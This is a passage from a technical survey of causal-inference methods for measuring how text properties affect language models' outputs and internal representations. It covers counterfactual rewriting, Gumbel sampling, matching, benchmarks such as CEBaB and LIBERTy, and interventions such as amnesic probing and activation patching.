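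In another test, they measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier. They selected reviews so that the proportion of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but became increasingly negative, and RATE's estimate barely changed. A third test, of the effect of helpfulness on a reward model, is less persuasive because the estimates from both rewriting methods were nearly constant.

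For several leading reward models, the naive estimator gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reward models' reported preference for long answers may therefore come partly from other features of those answers.

A second rewrite can't help if the property doesn't apply to the text. One original text was a question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. It had no obvious sentiment, but after two rewrites the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues excluded datasets where this happened often. They checked the rewrites by reading them, and acknowledge that judging their quality is ultimately subjective.

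### From a score to a vector

Reber and colleagues proved their theorem for a score, which is a single number, so using RATE on representations would require extending the theorem. The argument below is based on their proof but is not a published result.

Each entry of a vector is a number, so the theorem applies to each entry separately. If the assumptions hold for every entry, the average difference between the two rewrites' vectors is an unbiased estimate of the vector ATE. The theorem requires scores to be bounded, and the entries are bounded because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many possible inputs.

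The researcher would first have to decide which vector to compare. *Programador* and *programadora* occupy the same place in their sentences, but a rewritten review may have no word that corresponds to "lobster". The researcher could instead use the vector for the last token or the average over all tokens, since every text has both. But the average depends on how many words the review devotes to each subject, so it will shift if the rewriter adds a sentence about the decor.

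The assumption that side effects simply add is much harder to defend for a vector with hundreds of entries than for one score. For example, a model may split the misspelled "terribel" into different tokens from "terrible". The typo could then change how strongly the word affects the vector, so sentiment and spelling would interact.

In that case, RATE would still estimate a meaningful causal effect if the side effects have the same distribution in both rewrites. The average difference is then the effect of sentiment in texts with the rewriter's spelling and style, which are a different population from the original reviews. The topics still come from real reviews, but a language model has written both texts in every comparison. This is a considerable loss for a researcher who chose natural text to learn about ordinary writing.

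Unbiased averages also don't guarantee correct results for everything calculated from the individual differences. Let Δ be the true effect in one text, and suppose that both assumptions hold and that the two rewrites' side effects are independent. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \delta \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert b(\xi) - \mathbb{E}[b(\xi)] \rVert^2$$

The last term is noise from the rewriter's inconsistency. It averages out of the ATE but makes the individual effects look longer and more varied than they are. The main direction of change found by principal component analysis might reflect the rewriter's habits. Rewriting each text several times would help, because the variation among rewrites of the same text shows how large the noise is.

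A third rewrite could test whether side effects accumulate. The first and third rewrites of a positive review are both negative, so a consistent difference between their vectors would mean that repeated rewriting was changing something besides sentiment.

### Keeping the model's random choices fixed

When a language model wrote the original text, researchers know exactly how it chose each word, so they can also ask what a slightly different model would have written with the same random draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*.

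A language model gives every possible next word a score ℓ(w). Usually a program converts these scores into probabilities and draws a word at random. An equivalent procedure adds an independent random number u(w) to each score and picks the word with the highest total:

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \,[\,\ell(w) + u_t(w)\,]$$

If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, each word comes up with exactly the probability the model gives it. All the randomness is in u, so a researcher can change the model while keeping u the same.

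For example, suppose a model is completing a sentence about where the Louvre is. It gives Paris a score of 2.0 and Rome 0.5, and the random numbers added to these scores are 0.3 and 1.1. The model picks Paris because its total is higher, at 2.3 against 1.6. If an edit to the model swaps the two scores and the random numbers stay the same, the model picks Rome, at 3.1 against 0.8. Where the edit doesn't affect the scores, the model picks the same word as before, so the two texts don't differ just by chance.

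The random numbers used to generate an existing text are usually unknown, but the text limits what they could have been. If the model wrote "Paris", then "Paris" had the highest total of model score and random number. The algorithm of Ravfogel and colleagues draws a plausible value for that total, then draws lower totals for all the other words. Subtracting the model's scores from these totals gives the random numbers, which the altered model uses to write its version of the text.

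They used the method to look for side effects of direct changes to a model. One technique, MEMIT, edits a fact stored in a model's weights, and they used it to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. They had the original model continue the openings of 500 random Wikipedia sentences. Few of these were related to the Louvre, so an ideal edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged. The texts still changed by about 10–15%, even though MEMIT was the most precise technique they tried. An early difference can grow because each word depends on the ones before it.

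When the edit was applied to 75 sentences that did place the Louvre in Paris, 45.4% of the new versions still mentioned Paris. The edit also changed other details, and in one example the museum's founder became a pope. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such changes as side effects of the edit or as associations the model has learned. A pope is a more plausible founder in Rome than in Paris, so some of these changes may also be reasonable consequences of the move, like the dessert that the diner stayed for.

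The method depends on a choice that can't be settled with data, because other ways of drawing words produce the same probabilities but different counterfactual texts. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice by its long use in research on how people make decisions. For a review written by a person, the inferred random numbers describe how the model might have produced the text, not what the diner was thinking.

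### Steering a model as it writes

A researcher can also strengthen the desired property inside the model as it writes, instead of describing it in a prompt. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that decomposes a model's vectors into directions. One of their datasets contains public comments at Californian city council meetings, labelled civil or uncivil. They look for features that differ between the two groups and choose ones whose descriptions fit the desired property.

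A language model writes a response to a text while a program increases the chosen feature at every token. The researchers did this for 300 texts from each dataset at 25 strengths, starting from zero. They scored each feature on how steadily the measured concept grew with the strength and on whether the writing stayed coherent. Features from the middle layers scored highest in all three models tested.

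Responses to the same text at different strengths can differ in almost every word, because they are not edits of one another. Feldman and colleagues call them "quasi-counterfactuals" because increasing one feature usually affects related ones. For example, a more civil response may also be longer or more formal.

Controlling for everything else in the text with an embedding, a vector that summarises it, is difficult because a good embedding also encodes whether the response is civil. Once the analysis controls for the embedding, no civil and uncivil responses remain that are otherwise alike, so positivity fails. A poor embedding avoids this problem but misses confounders.

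Their compromise is to remove the treatment from the embedding. They predict each entry of the embedding from the treatment, subtract the prediction and control for what is left. They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ limits how much the other features of treated and untreated texts still differ after the adjustment, and L limits how strongly the outcome responds to those features. The bound is useful only if δ and L are both small, and neither is easy to measure.

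In simulations, controlling for the adjusted embeddings reduced the bias substantially compared with controlling for the full embedding. But the researchers generated the simulated outcomes from those same adjusted embeddings, so their method controlled for exactly the information that contained the confounding. Real outcomes might depend on features that the adjustment removes.

Steered texts would also be an awkward way to study the representations of the model that wrote them. The researcher would have chosen the steering direction in advance, so finding it again in that model's vectors would not be very surprising. Having a different model read the texts would be a better test.

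### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Researchers need to know how much the model responds to rewording alone, however they obtain their counterfactuals. Yang and colleagues propose a paraphrase baseline, which tests whether the intended edit has a larger effect than separately rewording the same text without changing the property.

An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answers to medical questions about equally often after gender swaps and paraphrases. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers after 7.4% of the gender swaps and 6.0% of the paraphrases, a statistically significant difference of about 13 questions out of 919. Rewording alone therefore didn't account for all of the larger model's changes after gender swaps, but the remaining effect of gender was small.

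The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues had a language model reword 5% of the tokens in medical cases, another model changed its answer to one question about 6% of the time. This rose to 14% when 60% of the tokens were reworded. They therefore measure what share of the tokens an edit changes and ask for a paraphrase that changes a similar share.

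They used this baseline to re-examine an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for a more expressive style and all in the smaller model. Of 14 effects that exceeded the randomness of the model's answers, 12 disappeared when compared with paraphrases, so allowing for randomness alone was not enough.

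The method can still detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed the smaller model's answer in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%. Weak effects are harder to detect, partly because the tests used only 100 cases. A paraphrase may also slightly change a patient's story, which raises the baseline. A result below the baseline therefore doesn't prove that the property has no effect.

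In examples from *perturber* (2026), a doubled space or a typo in a science question made a model switch from the right answer to a wrong one, although another model had judged the meaning unchanged. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a baseline built from one kind of rewording may miss a model's sensitivity to other kinds.

When measuring changes in representations, it matters whether the baseline is for the size of the changes or their average. In a test on biographies, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the gender changed a model's guess between professor and nurse only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But editing biographies to describe women consistently shifted the model towards "nurse". The shift was usually too small to change the guess, and it became clear only when they took its direction into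 account.

The same could happen with vectors. Suppose that an edit and a paraphrase each move a text's vector by a distance of 10. The paraphrases move it in random directions, while the edits share a component of length 2. Comparing distances would show no difference. But the average change over 400 texts would have a length of about 0.5 (10/√400) for the paraphrases and about 2.1 for the edits. An ATE is such an average, so random sensitivity to wording affects it less than it affects a flip rate.

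The paraphrases' average would be larger if the paraphraser had consistent habits, such as correcting typos. This suggests a variation on RATE in which a language model writes two versions of each original, one that changes the property and one that keeps it, and the researcher compares the two versions. The model would have polished each version once, so the estimate in the earlier example would be 2.0 even if polish accumulated with every rewrite. Neither Reber and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues test this design. It would work only if the model polished both versions equally, which is doubtful when changing the sentiment takes a complete rewrite and keeping it takes a few synonyms.

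## Matching passages that already exist

Every rewriter, human or machine, leaves traces of its own habits in the text. Matching avoids this by comparing two passages that people wrote independently, but the two usually differ in much more than the property under study.

### How matching works

Suppose we want to know how service affects a model's response to the invented review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The procedure in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* has four steps:

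1. Label every review in a corpus for service and for the confounders, here food, ambiance and noise. A classifier can do most of this after training on a smaller set that people have labelled.
2. Collect the reviews with good service. These are the candidates.
3. Find the candidate most similar to the original review.
4. Run the model on both reviews and subtract one result from the other.

A suitable match would be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." Both reviews praise the food and ambiance, and neither mentions noise, but only the second praises the service.

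If φ(x) is a vector that summarises review x, the match in step 3 is

$$m(x) = \arg\max_{x' \,\in\, \text{candidates}} \cos(\varphi(x), \varphi(x'))$$

and the estimated effect is h(m(x)) − h(x). Here h can be the model's output, such as a predicted star rating, or its representation of the review.

The lobster and pizza reviews also differ in their wording and their dishes. Over many pairs, such differences average out, like the random effects of paraphrasing, unless they are correlated with good service. If satisfied customers write shorter reviews, for example, the average will include the effect of length no matter how many pairs are used.

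### What counts as similar

The simplest approach is to pick any candidate with the same labels for food, ambiance and noise. This doesn't control for anything unlabelled, and sometimes no candidate has the right combination of labels.

Another option is to match on a general embedding from a language model trained for other purposes. It captures dishes, style and much else that nobody labelled. However, it doesn't distinguish confounders from other features, so the closest candidate may be a review that mentions lobster but complains about the decor.

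*Faithful Explanations* trains an encoder specifically for matching. For the lobster review, training pulls two kinds of text closer:

- rewrites by ChatGPT that change only the service, such as "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter"
- real reviews with good service and the same other labels, such as the one about pizza

It pushes away rewrites that change the wrong thing, such as "Excellent lobster and rude waiter", which drops the decor. It also pushes away real reviews whose other labels don't match. With one text x₊ to pull closer and one text x₋ to push away, the training loss is

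$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau} + e^{s(x, x_-)/\tau}}$$

where s is cosine similarity and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. If τ is 0.1 and the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is about 0.13. It rises to 2.13 if they are the other way round. The full method adds up six such terms, which together rank the correct rewrites first, then the correct matches, the wrong rewrites and the wrong matches. ChatGPT is needed only for training, and matching is then up to 1,000 times faster than generating a rewrite.

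The paper tested these approaches on CEBaB in the same way as its rewrites, with the crowdworkers' edits as the reference. Lower errors are better:

| How the comparison text was obtained | One text | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Same labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| General embedding (RoBERTa) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| General sentence embedding | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Sentence embedding tuned to predict the star rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
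| Encoder trained for matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.28–0.32 | 0.24–0.29 |

Matching by labels and by general embeddings worked about equally well, and the specially trained encoder did somewhat better. Much of the error with a single match seems to be noise, because ten random candidates gave a better estimate than one carefully labelled match. More matches help only up to a point, presumably because each additional one is less similar to the original.

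Rewriting did much better than any kind of matching, but the comparison is biased towards it. The crowdworkers wrote the reference versions by editing the original review, so those versions and the machine rewrites both keep most of its wording.

The small corpus probably limited the matching more than the encoder did. Matches had to come from only about 730 reviews, minus those with the wrong value of the property. When the researchers added the crowdworkers' edits to the candidates, the trained encoder's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. This suggests that the encoder could find a nearly ideal counterfactual when one was available, but the unedited reviews rarely included one.

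### A baseline that was hard to beat

Matching first appeared on CEBaB as a simple baseline. Abraham and colleagues used a classifier to predict each review's labels, then drew a random unedited review with the labels the counterfactual should have. They compared this baseline with six published methods for explaining a classifier's ratings. Only INLP (which removes a concept from a model's vectors) and S-Learner (a regression on the labels) equalled it on any distance measure.

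The comparison favored matching, which used both the predicted labels and the direction of the change, such as from bad service to good. CausaLM, which trains a copy of the model to forget a concept, had neither. Also, CausaLM and INLP can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, which put them at a disadvantage whenever the reference replaced criticism with praise. The result is good evidence that labels are useful, but weaker evidence about which method is best when all have the same labels.

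Matched reviews can also serve as training data. Wu and colleagues train a causal proxy model, a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier. It learns to give the same ratings as the classifier on real reviews. It also learns to predict the classifier's rating of a counterfactual from the original review and an added token meaning, for example, "good service". They trained one version on matched pairs and another on crowdworkers' edits. The errors for a BERT classifier were:

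| Distance measure | Best earlier method | Trained on matched pairs | Trained on human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Direction (cosine) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Size | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Matched pairs outnumbered edited pairs almost four to one but produced only 25% to 54% of the improvement. Matching is still useful when thousands of human edits would be too expensive, because it beat every earlier method tested.

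A variant of the proxy stores concepts in its hidden states. For BERT, Wu and colleagues reserve a 192-number slice of one token's layer-10 vector for each concept. To simulate good service, they copy the service slice from any review with good service into the proxy's run on the lobster review. They train the proxy to output the classifier's rating of the counterfactual. The slice is the proxy's only source of information about the change, so training forces the proxy to store service there.

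This variant changes the proxy's internal vectors, so it doesn't reveal where the original classifier stores information about service. The scores still measure how well the proxy predicts the classifier's ratings. The proxy also doesn't fully separate service from other concepts. When Wu and colleagues traced which words in one review influenced the rating through the service slice, "friendly" and "waiter" stood out, but so did "delicious".

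### A benchmark that reverses the ranking

To get reference effects without crowdworkers' edits, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, generated three datasets from causal models that they had specified themselves:

| Type of text | What a model has to predict | Pairs | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with nurses | Risk of violence at work | 1,317 | 351 |
| Forum posts about symptoms | Disease | 932 | 311 |
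| Applicants' personal statements | Quality of the applicant | 998 | 313 |

Equations set the value of each concept from its causes and some random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, an author persona and a template that fixes the structure. To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept and use the equations to update the concepts that depend on it. Changing an applicant's gender, for example, can also change their education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes the text again with the same noise, persona and template.

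GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word and the two texts don't differ by chance. The reference effect is the difference between a model's outputs on the two texts. It is exact for this artificial process, but changing a concept may still alter an early word and, through it, much of the later wording, and the reference effect includes these side effects.

Toker and colleagues report the average error and order-faithfulness, which is how often a method correctly predicts which of two possible changes to the same text has the larger effect on a given output. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

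| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Match on an embedding tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match on the predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match on a general sentence embedding | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match on a pretrained DeBERTa embedding | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

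Rewriting was the best approach on CEBaB, but here it did worse than every kind of matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting does well on CEBaB because a language model can imitate how crowdworkers edit a short review. Their own references and the candidates for matching come from the same causal process. Each benchmark therefore favours texts produced in the same way as its references, and neither ranking shows which approach would work better on text by real authors.

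They describe their results for the different kinds of matching as similar to those on CEBaB, but one result clearly differs. An embedding tuned to predict the label did best here, whereas on CEBaB one tuned to predict the star rating was no better than a random candidate.

One possible reason is that such an embedding places texts with similar predictions together. The nearest review with good service may then be one with a similar overall rating, perhaps because its food was worse. This pushes the estimated effect towards zero, which causes a large error only when the true effect is large. The tuned embedding had an error of 0.16 when the model being explained was a DeBERTa tuned for the same task, and 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. Some of its success may therefore come from resembling the model it helps to explain.

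### From ratings to representations

These comparisons all score estimates of a model's outputs, and none measures how well matching recovers the effect of a property on the explained model's internal vectors. A researcher can simply subtract the vectors of two matched texts, as with their ratings, but choosing the matches requires more care.

Using the model's own vectors to find similar texts would make the estimated effect too small, because the closest match is the candidate with the smallest measured difference. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is 0 for the original review, and four otherwise comparable reviews with good service have values of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The average effect is 2.0, but the nearest candidate gives an estimate of 0.5. Matching on labels avoids this problem, while using a separate encoder may only reduce it, because different language models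 often represent texts in similar ways.

### When an embedding reveals too much

The problem that Feldman and colleagues had with embeddings also affects matching. An embedding detailed enough to capture the confounders usually captures the property being studied as well. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) illustrates this with the reviews "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" An analysis of sentiment should adjust for the type of product, because books and films may attract different proportions of positive reviews. But an embedding of the whole text encodes "loved" and "hated" as well as the product, so positive and negative reviews occupy separate regions and the overlap assumption fails.

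They prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let e be the probability that a text has the property, given its embedding. The best possible classifier is wrong about that text with probability min(e, 1 − e). If e lies between α and 1 − α, this is at least α. The classifier's overall error rate R must therefore be at least α times the share of such texts, which gives

$$P(\alpha \le e \le 1 - \alpha) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

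If a classifier can tell positive from negative reviews with 1% error, at most 10% of the reviews have a probability of being positive between 0.1 and 0.9. An accurate probe is therefore a sign that matching may be difficult, though it is often taken as a good sign about an embedding.

Matching can hide this failure because there is always a nearest candidate, however far away it is. The *Faithful Explanations* comparison included matching on the propensity score, the probability that a text has the property. This method's error on CEBaB was 0.70, slightly worse than with random candidates. The classifier computed the score from the whole review, including the words about service. For a review with a rude waiter, the good-service review with the closest score was therefore probably one that the classifier had scored wrongly.

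Neubrander and colleagues recommend masking the words that define the property before computing the embedding. Both example reviews then begin "I ___ this", and the embedding can still distinguish a book from a movie. If the masked text gives no information about the property beyond what the confounders give, overlap is as good as it would be with the confounders themselves.

They tested this in simulations with a topic model, which describes a document by the share of its words from each topic. Without masking, 99.98% of documents had a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Masking reduced that figure to 1.7%. It also reduced the bias of a weighted estimate from 0.090 to 0.009, for a true effect of 0.5.

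Removing all information about the property from the embedding doesn't reduce the bias. Neubrander and colleagues tried LEACE, an algorithm that erases everything a linear classifier could use to predict the property. Overlap was then nearly perfect, but the bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment. Confounders are by definition related to the property, so erasing everything related to it erases them too. After LEACE, the average embedding is the same for texts with and without the property, so a linear adjustment has nothing to correct. Feldman and colleagues subtract from each entry of the embedding whatever the property predicts, and their method has the same weakness if the later adjustment is linear.

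Masking was less successful with a language model and real Amazon reviews. With simulated yes-or-no outcomes and strong confounding, it reduced the bias from 0.235 to 0.100, so over 40% remained. It also requires a list of words that define the property. Such a list can easily include "loved" and "hated", but it would miss a complaint like "the soup was cold", which contains no negative words. These experiments measured simulated reader responses rather than representations, but the loss of overlap comes from the embedding, so it would affect either outcome.

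### Measuring the trade-off

Lin and colleagues provide two measures for choosing how much of the surrounding text to describe. Fidelity, σ², is the average squared error when predicting the outcome from the property and the description. Overlap, ν², is the average squared weight that the analysis gives to a text. Lower is better for both. For an average over the whole corpus, the weight is 1/e for a text with the property and −1/(1 − e) for one without it, so

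$$\nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{e} + \frac{1}{1-e}\right]$$

If e is 0.5 for every text, ν² is 4. If it is 0.01 for every text, ν² is about 101. Their limit on the bias from whatever the description leaves out is

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

where C_Y and C_D describe how strongly the omitted features relate to the outcome and to the weights. Going from 0.5 to 0.01 makes ν about five times as large, so a richer description would have to cut σ to a fifth to keep the limit unchanged. The researcher has to guess C_Y and C_D. To compare descriptions without them, Lin and colleagues divide the size of the estimated effect by σν and prefer a higher result.

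In a simulation with Amazon reviews, describing the text by more categories of words improved fidelity and worsened overlap, but the estimates moved closer to the truth. A test on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, which compared estimates with a clinical trial, was less conclusive because every confidence interval contained both the trial's result and zero. One high-dimensional embedding had especially poor overlap. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved this and brought the estimate closer to the trial's result.

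The trade-off is extreme for a language model's representation because the vector depends only on the text. A complete description of the text would predict the vector perfectly, so σ would be zero. But it would also determine the property, which makes ν infinite, so a useful description has to leave out some information about the text.

### Adjusting for what a noun means

Some studies find usable variation without pairing passages at all. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* adjusts for each noun's meaning when it measures how the gender of inanimate nouns affects writers' adjectives in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish:

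$$P(a \mid do(G = g)) = \sum_{n} P(a \mid g, n)\,P(n)$$

Here a is an adjective, g is a gender, and n is a vector for the noun's meaning. The study computes one set of vectors from Wikipedia text, after removing all adjectives and reducing every word to its dictionary form. This is a kind of masking, because adjectives and word endings would reveal the noun's gender. A second set comes from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings.

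Before adjustment, knowing the gender reduced the uncertainty about the adjective by 0.24 to 0.55 bits. After adjustment, the reduction was below 0.001 bits in every language. The paper calls the remaining relationship insignificant, though its permutation tests find a difference from results with shuffled genders. The argument against an effect therefore depends on the reduction being so small.

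Even that may be less convincing than it looks. Each noun has only one gender, so a classifier has to extrapolate to predict the adjectives for a masculine *mesa* ("table"). If the meaning vector identifies the noun, the classifier can learn the noun's usual adjectives and ignore gender. The estimate would then be close to zero whether or not gender mattered.

The Polish results add to this concern. The Polish WordNet vectors measured meaning poorly, correlating at only 0.09 with people's judgements of similarity, so we might expect adjusting for them to remove little confounding. Yet the estimate fell from 0.53 bits to less than a millionth of a bit. This drop weakens the study's support for leaving the arrow from gender to context out of the causal graph for the Spanish experiments. The study also measures writers' choices, not a language model's internals.

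### Words on either side of a cutoff

Tokenisation may explain part of the difference between the vectors for *programador* and *programadora*, and it offers a cleaner natural experiment. Comparing single-token words with multi-token words can't isolate its effect, because single-token words are much more common.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses the way tokenisers build their vocabularies. A common algorithm, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance, such as 32,000. The last token added and the first one left out are probably very similar, but the model receives the added one as a single unit and the other in pieces.

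This approach is a regression discontinuity design. Let k be a token's rank in the order of merging, K the cutoff and Y the average log-probability that the model gives to the token's characters. The effect is the jump at the cutoff:

$$\psi = \lim_{k \to K^-} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid k] - \lim_{k \to K^+} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid k]$$

Lesci and colleagues estimate the effect by fitting a line with a jump at the cutoff K to the tokens in a window of 5,000 around it. There is no overlap, because rank completely determines whether a token is in the vocabulary. The design instead relies on continuity, the assumption that the average log-probability would change smoothly with rank if there were no cutoff. This is plausible because the cutoff is a round number unrelated to any particular word.

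In a model with 57 million parameters, representing a string of characters as a single token raised its log-probability by 2.88, making it about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the increase was about 1, making the string 2.7 times as probable. For a given model size, sensitivity to tokenisation grew over most of training. Estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 tokens but stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

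The estimate strictly applies only to tokens near the cutoff, and it measures an effect on the model's output. The same design could measure the effect on representations if the researcher compared the vectors at the last token of each string. Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models, because developers rarely publish which tokens would have been added to the vocabulary next. A researcher with that list could check how much of the apparent effect of gender on *programadora* comes from splitting the word.

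## Editing the input compared with editing the activations

Comparing a model's vectors for two texts can't show which differences affect the output, so researchers also keep the text fixed and change part of the model's internal state. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) adds a practical reason for editing the vectors: edits to text are hard to automate and often produce clumsy sentences.

### Removing a property

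If a model relies on a property, removing that property from its vectors should make its output worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe for the property, removes the directions that the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats this until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the altered vectors.

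Removing anything from a vector could hurt the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. With its final-layer vectors intact, BERT identified 94% of the words in ordinary text. After the removals, its accuracy was as follows:

| Property | Accuracy of a probe for it | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
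|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical role | 76% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech clearly matters, since removing it lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Removing phrase starts did not lower accuracy, although a probe could find them fairly well. BERT may use phrase starts earlier, because removing them from its middle layers did lower accuracy slightly. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy, though six is a small sample.

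Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical roles are important too, but their evidence is weak. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, and random removal on that scale did almost as much harm. Both kinds of removal left BERT with 4.67% accuracy at predicting hidden words.

INLP removes only what a linear probe can detect, and it may remove correlated properties as well. Later layers can also restore some of the information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces INLP with two other removal methods. But even if a method removed part of speech perfectly, no sentence would lead BERT to compute the resulting vector, because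 every word has a part of speech.

### Flipping a property

Giving a property a different value is closer to what a counterfactual text does. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) does this with AlterRep. In one of its sentences, "The skater the officers love ___ happy", BERT should predict "is", because the blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love" and the verb must agree with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, a vector that wrongly encodes the blank as inside the clause should make "are" more likely.

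AlterRep starts from the directions that INLP finds. Let wᵢ be these directions, each of length 1, and let h_N be the part of the vector h that is perpendicular to all of them. The two altered vectors are

$$h^{\text{inside}} = h_N + \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i \qquad h^{\text{outside}} = h_N - \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i$$

where α sets the strength of the edit. If h is (0.5, 2), the only direction is the first entry and α is 4, the two results are (2, 2) and (−2, 2). Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4, so their edits made this part of the vector four times its natural size. They report similar trends for other values.

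Before the edits, BERT gave the wrong verb a probability of about 8%. The "inside" edit raised this by up to 14 percentage points, and the "outside" edit lowered it by up to 2. In sentences that BERT had got wrong, the "outside" edit lowered it by up to 16 points. The effects appeared only in the middle layers, although probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer. Random directions produced no such pattern. Editing the text could not have located the effect in these layers, because moving the blank into the clause requires a different sentence, which changes every layer.

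Ravfogel and colleagues used templated sentences. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* tested AlterRep on sentences from Wikipedia, using two measures from *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the property to its new value, and selectivity measures how little the edit changes another property. Both range from 0 to 1, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but scores zero overall because its completeness is zero.

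AlterRep changed the number of a sentence's subject with a completeness of 0.95 in a Llama model and nearly 1.00 in Pythia-70M, but its selectivity was only 0.65 and 0.32, respectively. Flipping the subject's number also disturbed what the vector encoded about the number of a different noun, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". Changing "keys" to "key" in the text leaves the word "cabinet" alone, but the model's encoding of "cabinet" might still shift.

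A simpler way to flip a property is to add the difference between two groups' average vectors, as in steering. Adding the naive estimate would also move a Spanish noun's vector towards childbirth. The paired estimate would avoid this, but it accounts for at most about a fifth of the squared length of a typical change in the BERT and RoBERTa models that Amini and colleagues studied. The shifted vector may therefore be far from the one the model would compute for the edited sentence.

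### Copying a vector from another text

Activation patching takes the new vector from the model's run on an actual text. When a GPT-style model has to continue the programmer sentence after *y estaba* ("and was") with *cansado* or *cansada* ("tired"), a researcher can use the feminine version of the sentence to test whether the noun's vector carries the gender:

1. Run the model on the feminine sentence and save the vector for *programadora* at one layer.
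2. Run the model on the masculine sentence, but replace the vector for *programador* at that layer with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and see how much more likely *cansada* becomes.

The experiment therefore needs only a pair of natural sentences. If the model splits the two nouns into different numbers of tokens, the researcher can copy just the last token's vector, but this no longer replaces the whole noun.

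*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) interprets such experiments with mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. In an example the paper takes from Pearl, a drug affects a disease directly but also gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which affects the disease as well. Aspirin is a mediator in this example. In a language model, the mediator can be a vector, a single neuron (one entry of a vector) or an attention head.

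Let y(x, z) be the outcome when the model reads text x with the mediator fixed at z, and let z(x) be the value that the mediator normally has for that text. If x is the original text and x′ the edited one, the three effects are

$$\text{total} = y(x', z(x')) - y(x, z(x))$$

$$\text{direct} = y(x', z(x)) - y(x, z(x))$$

$$\text{indirect} = y(x, z(x')) - y(x, z(x))$$

An input edit measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the text but keeps the mediator at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the text the same and changes only the mediator, as in the three steps above.

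Vig and colleagues measure relative changes instead of differences. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

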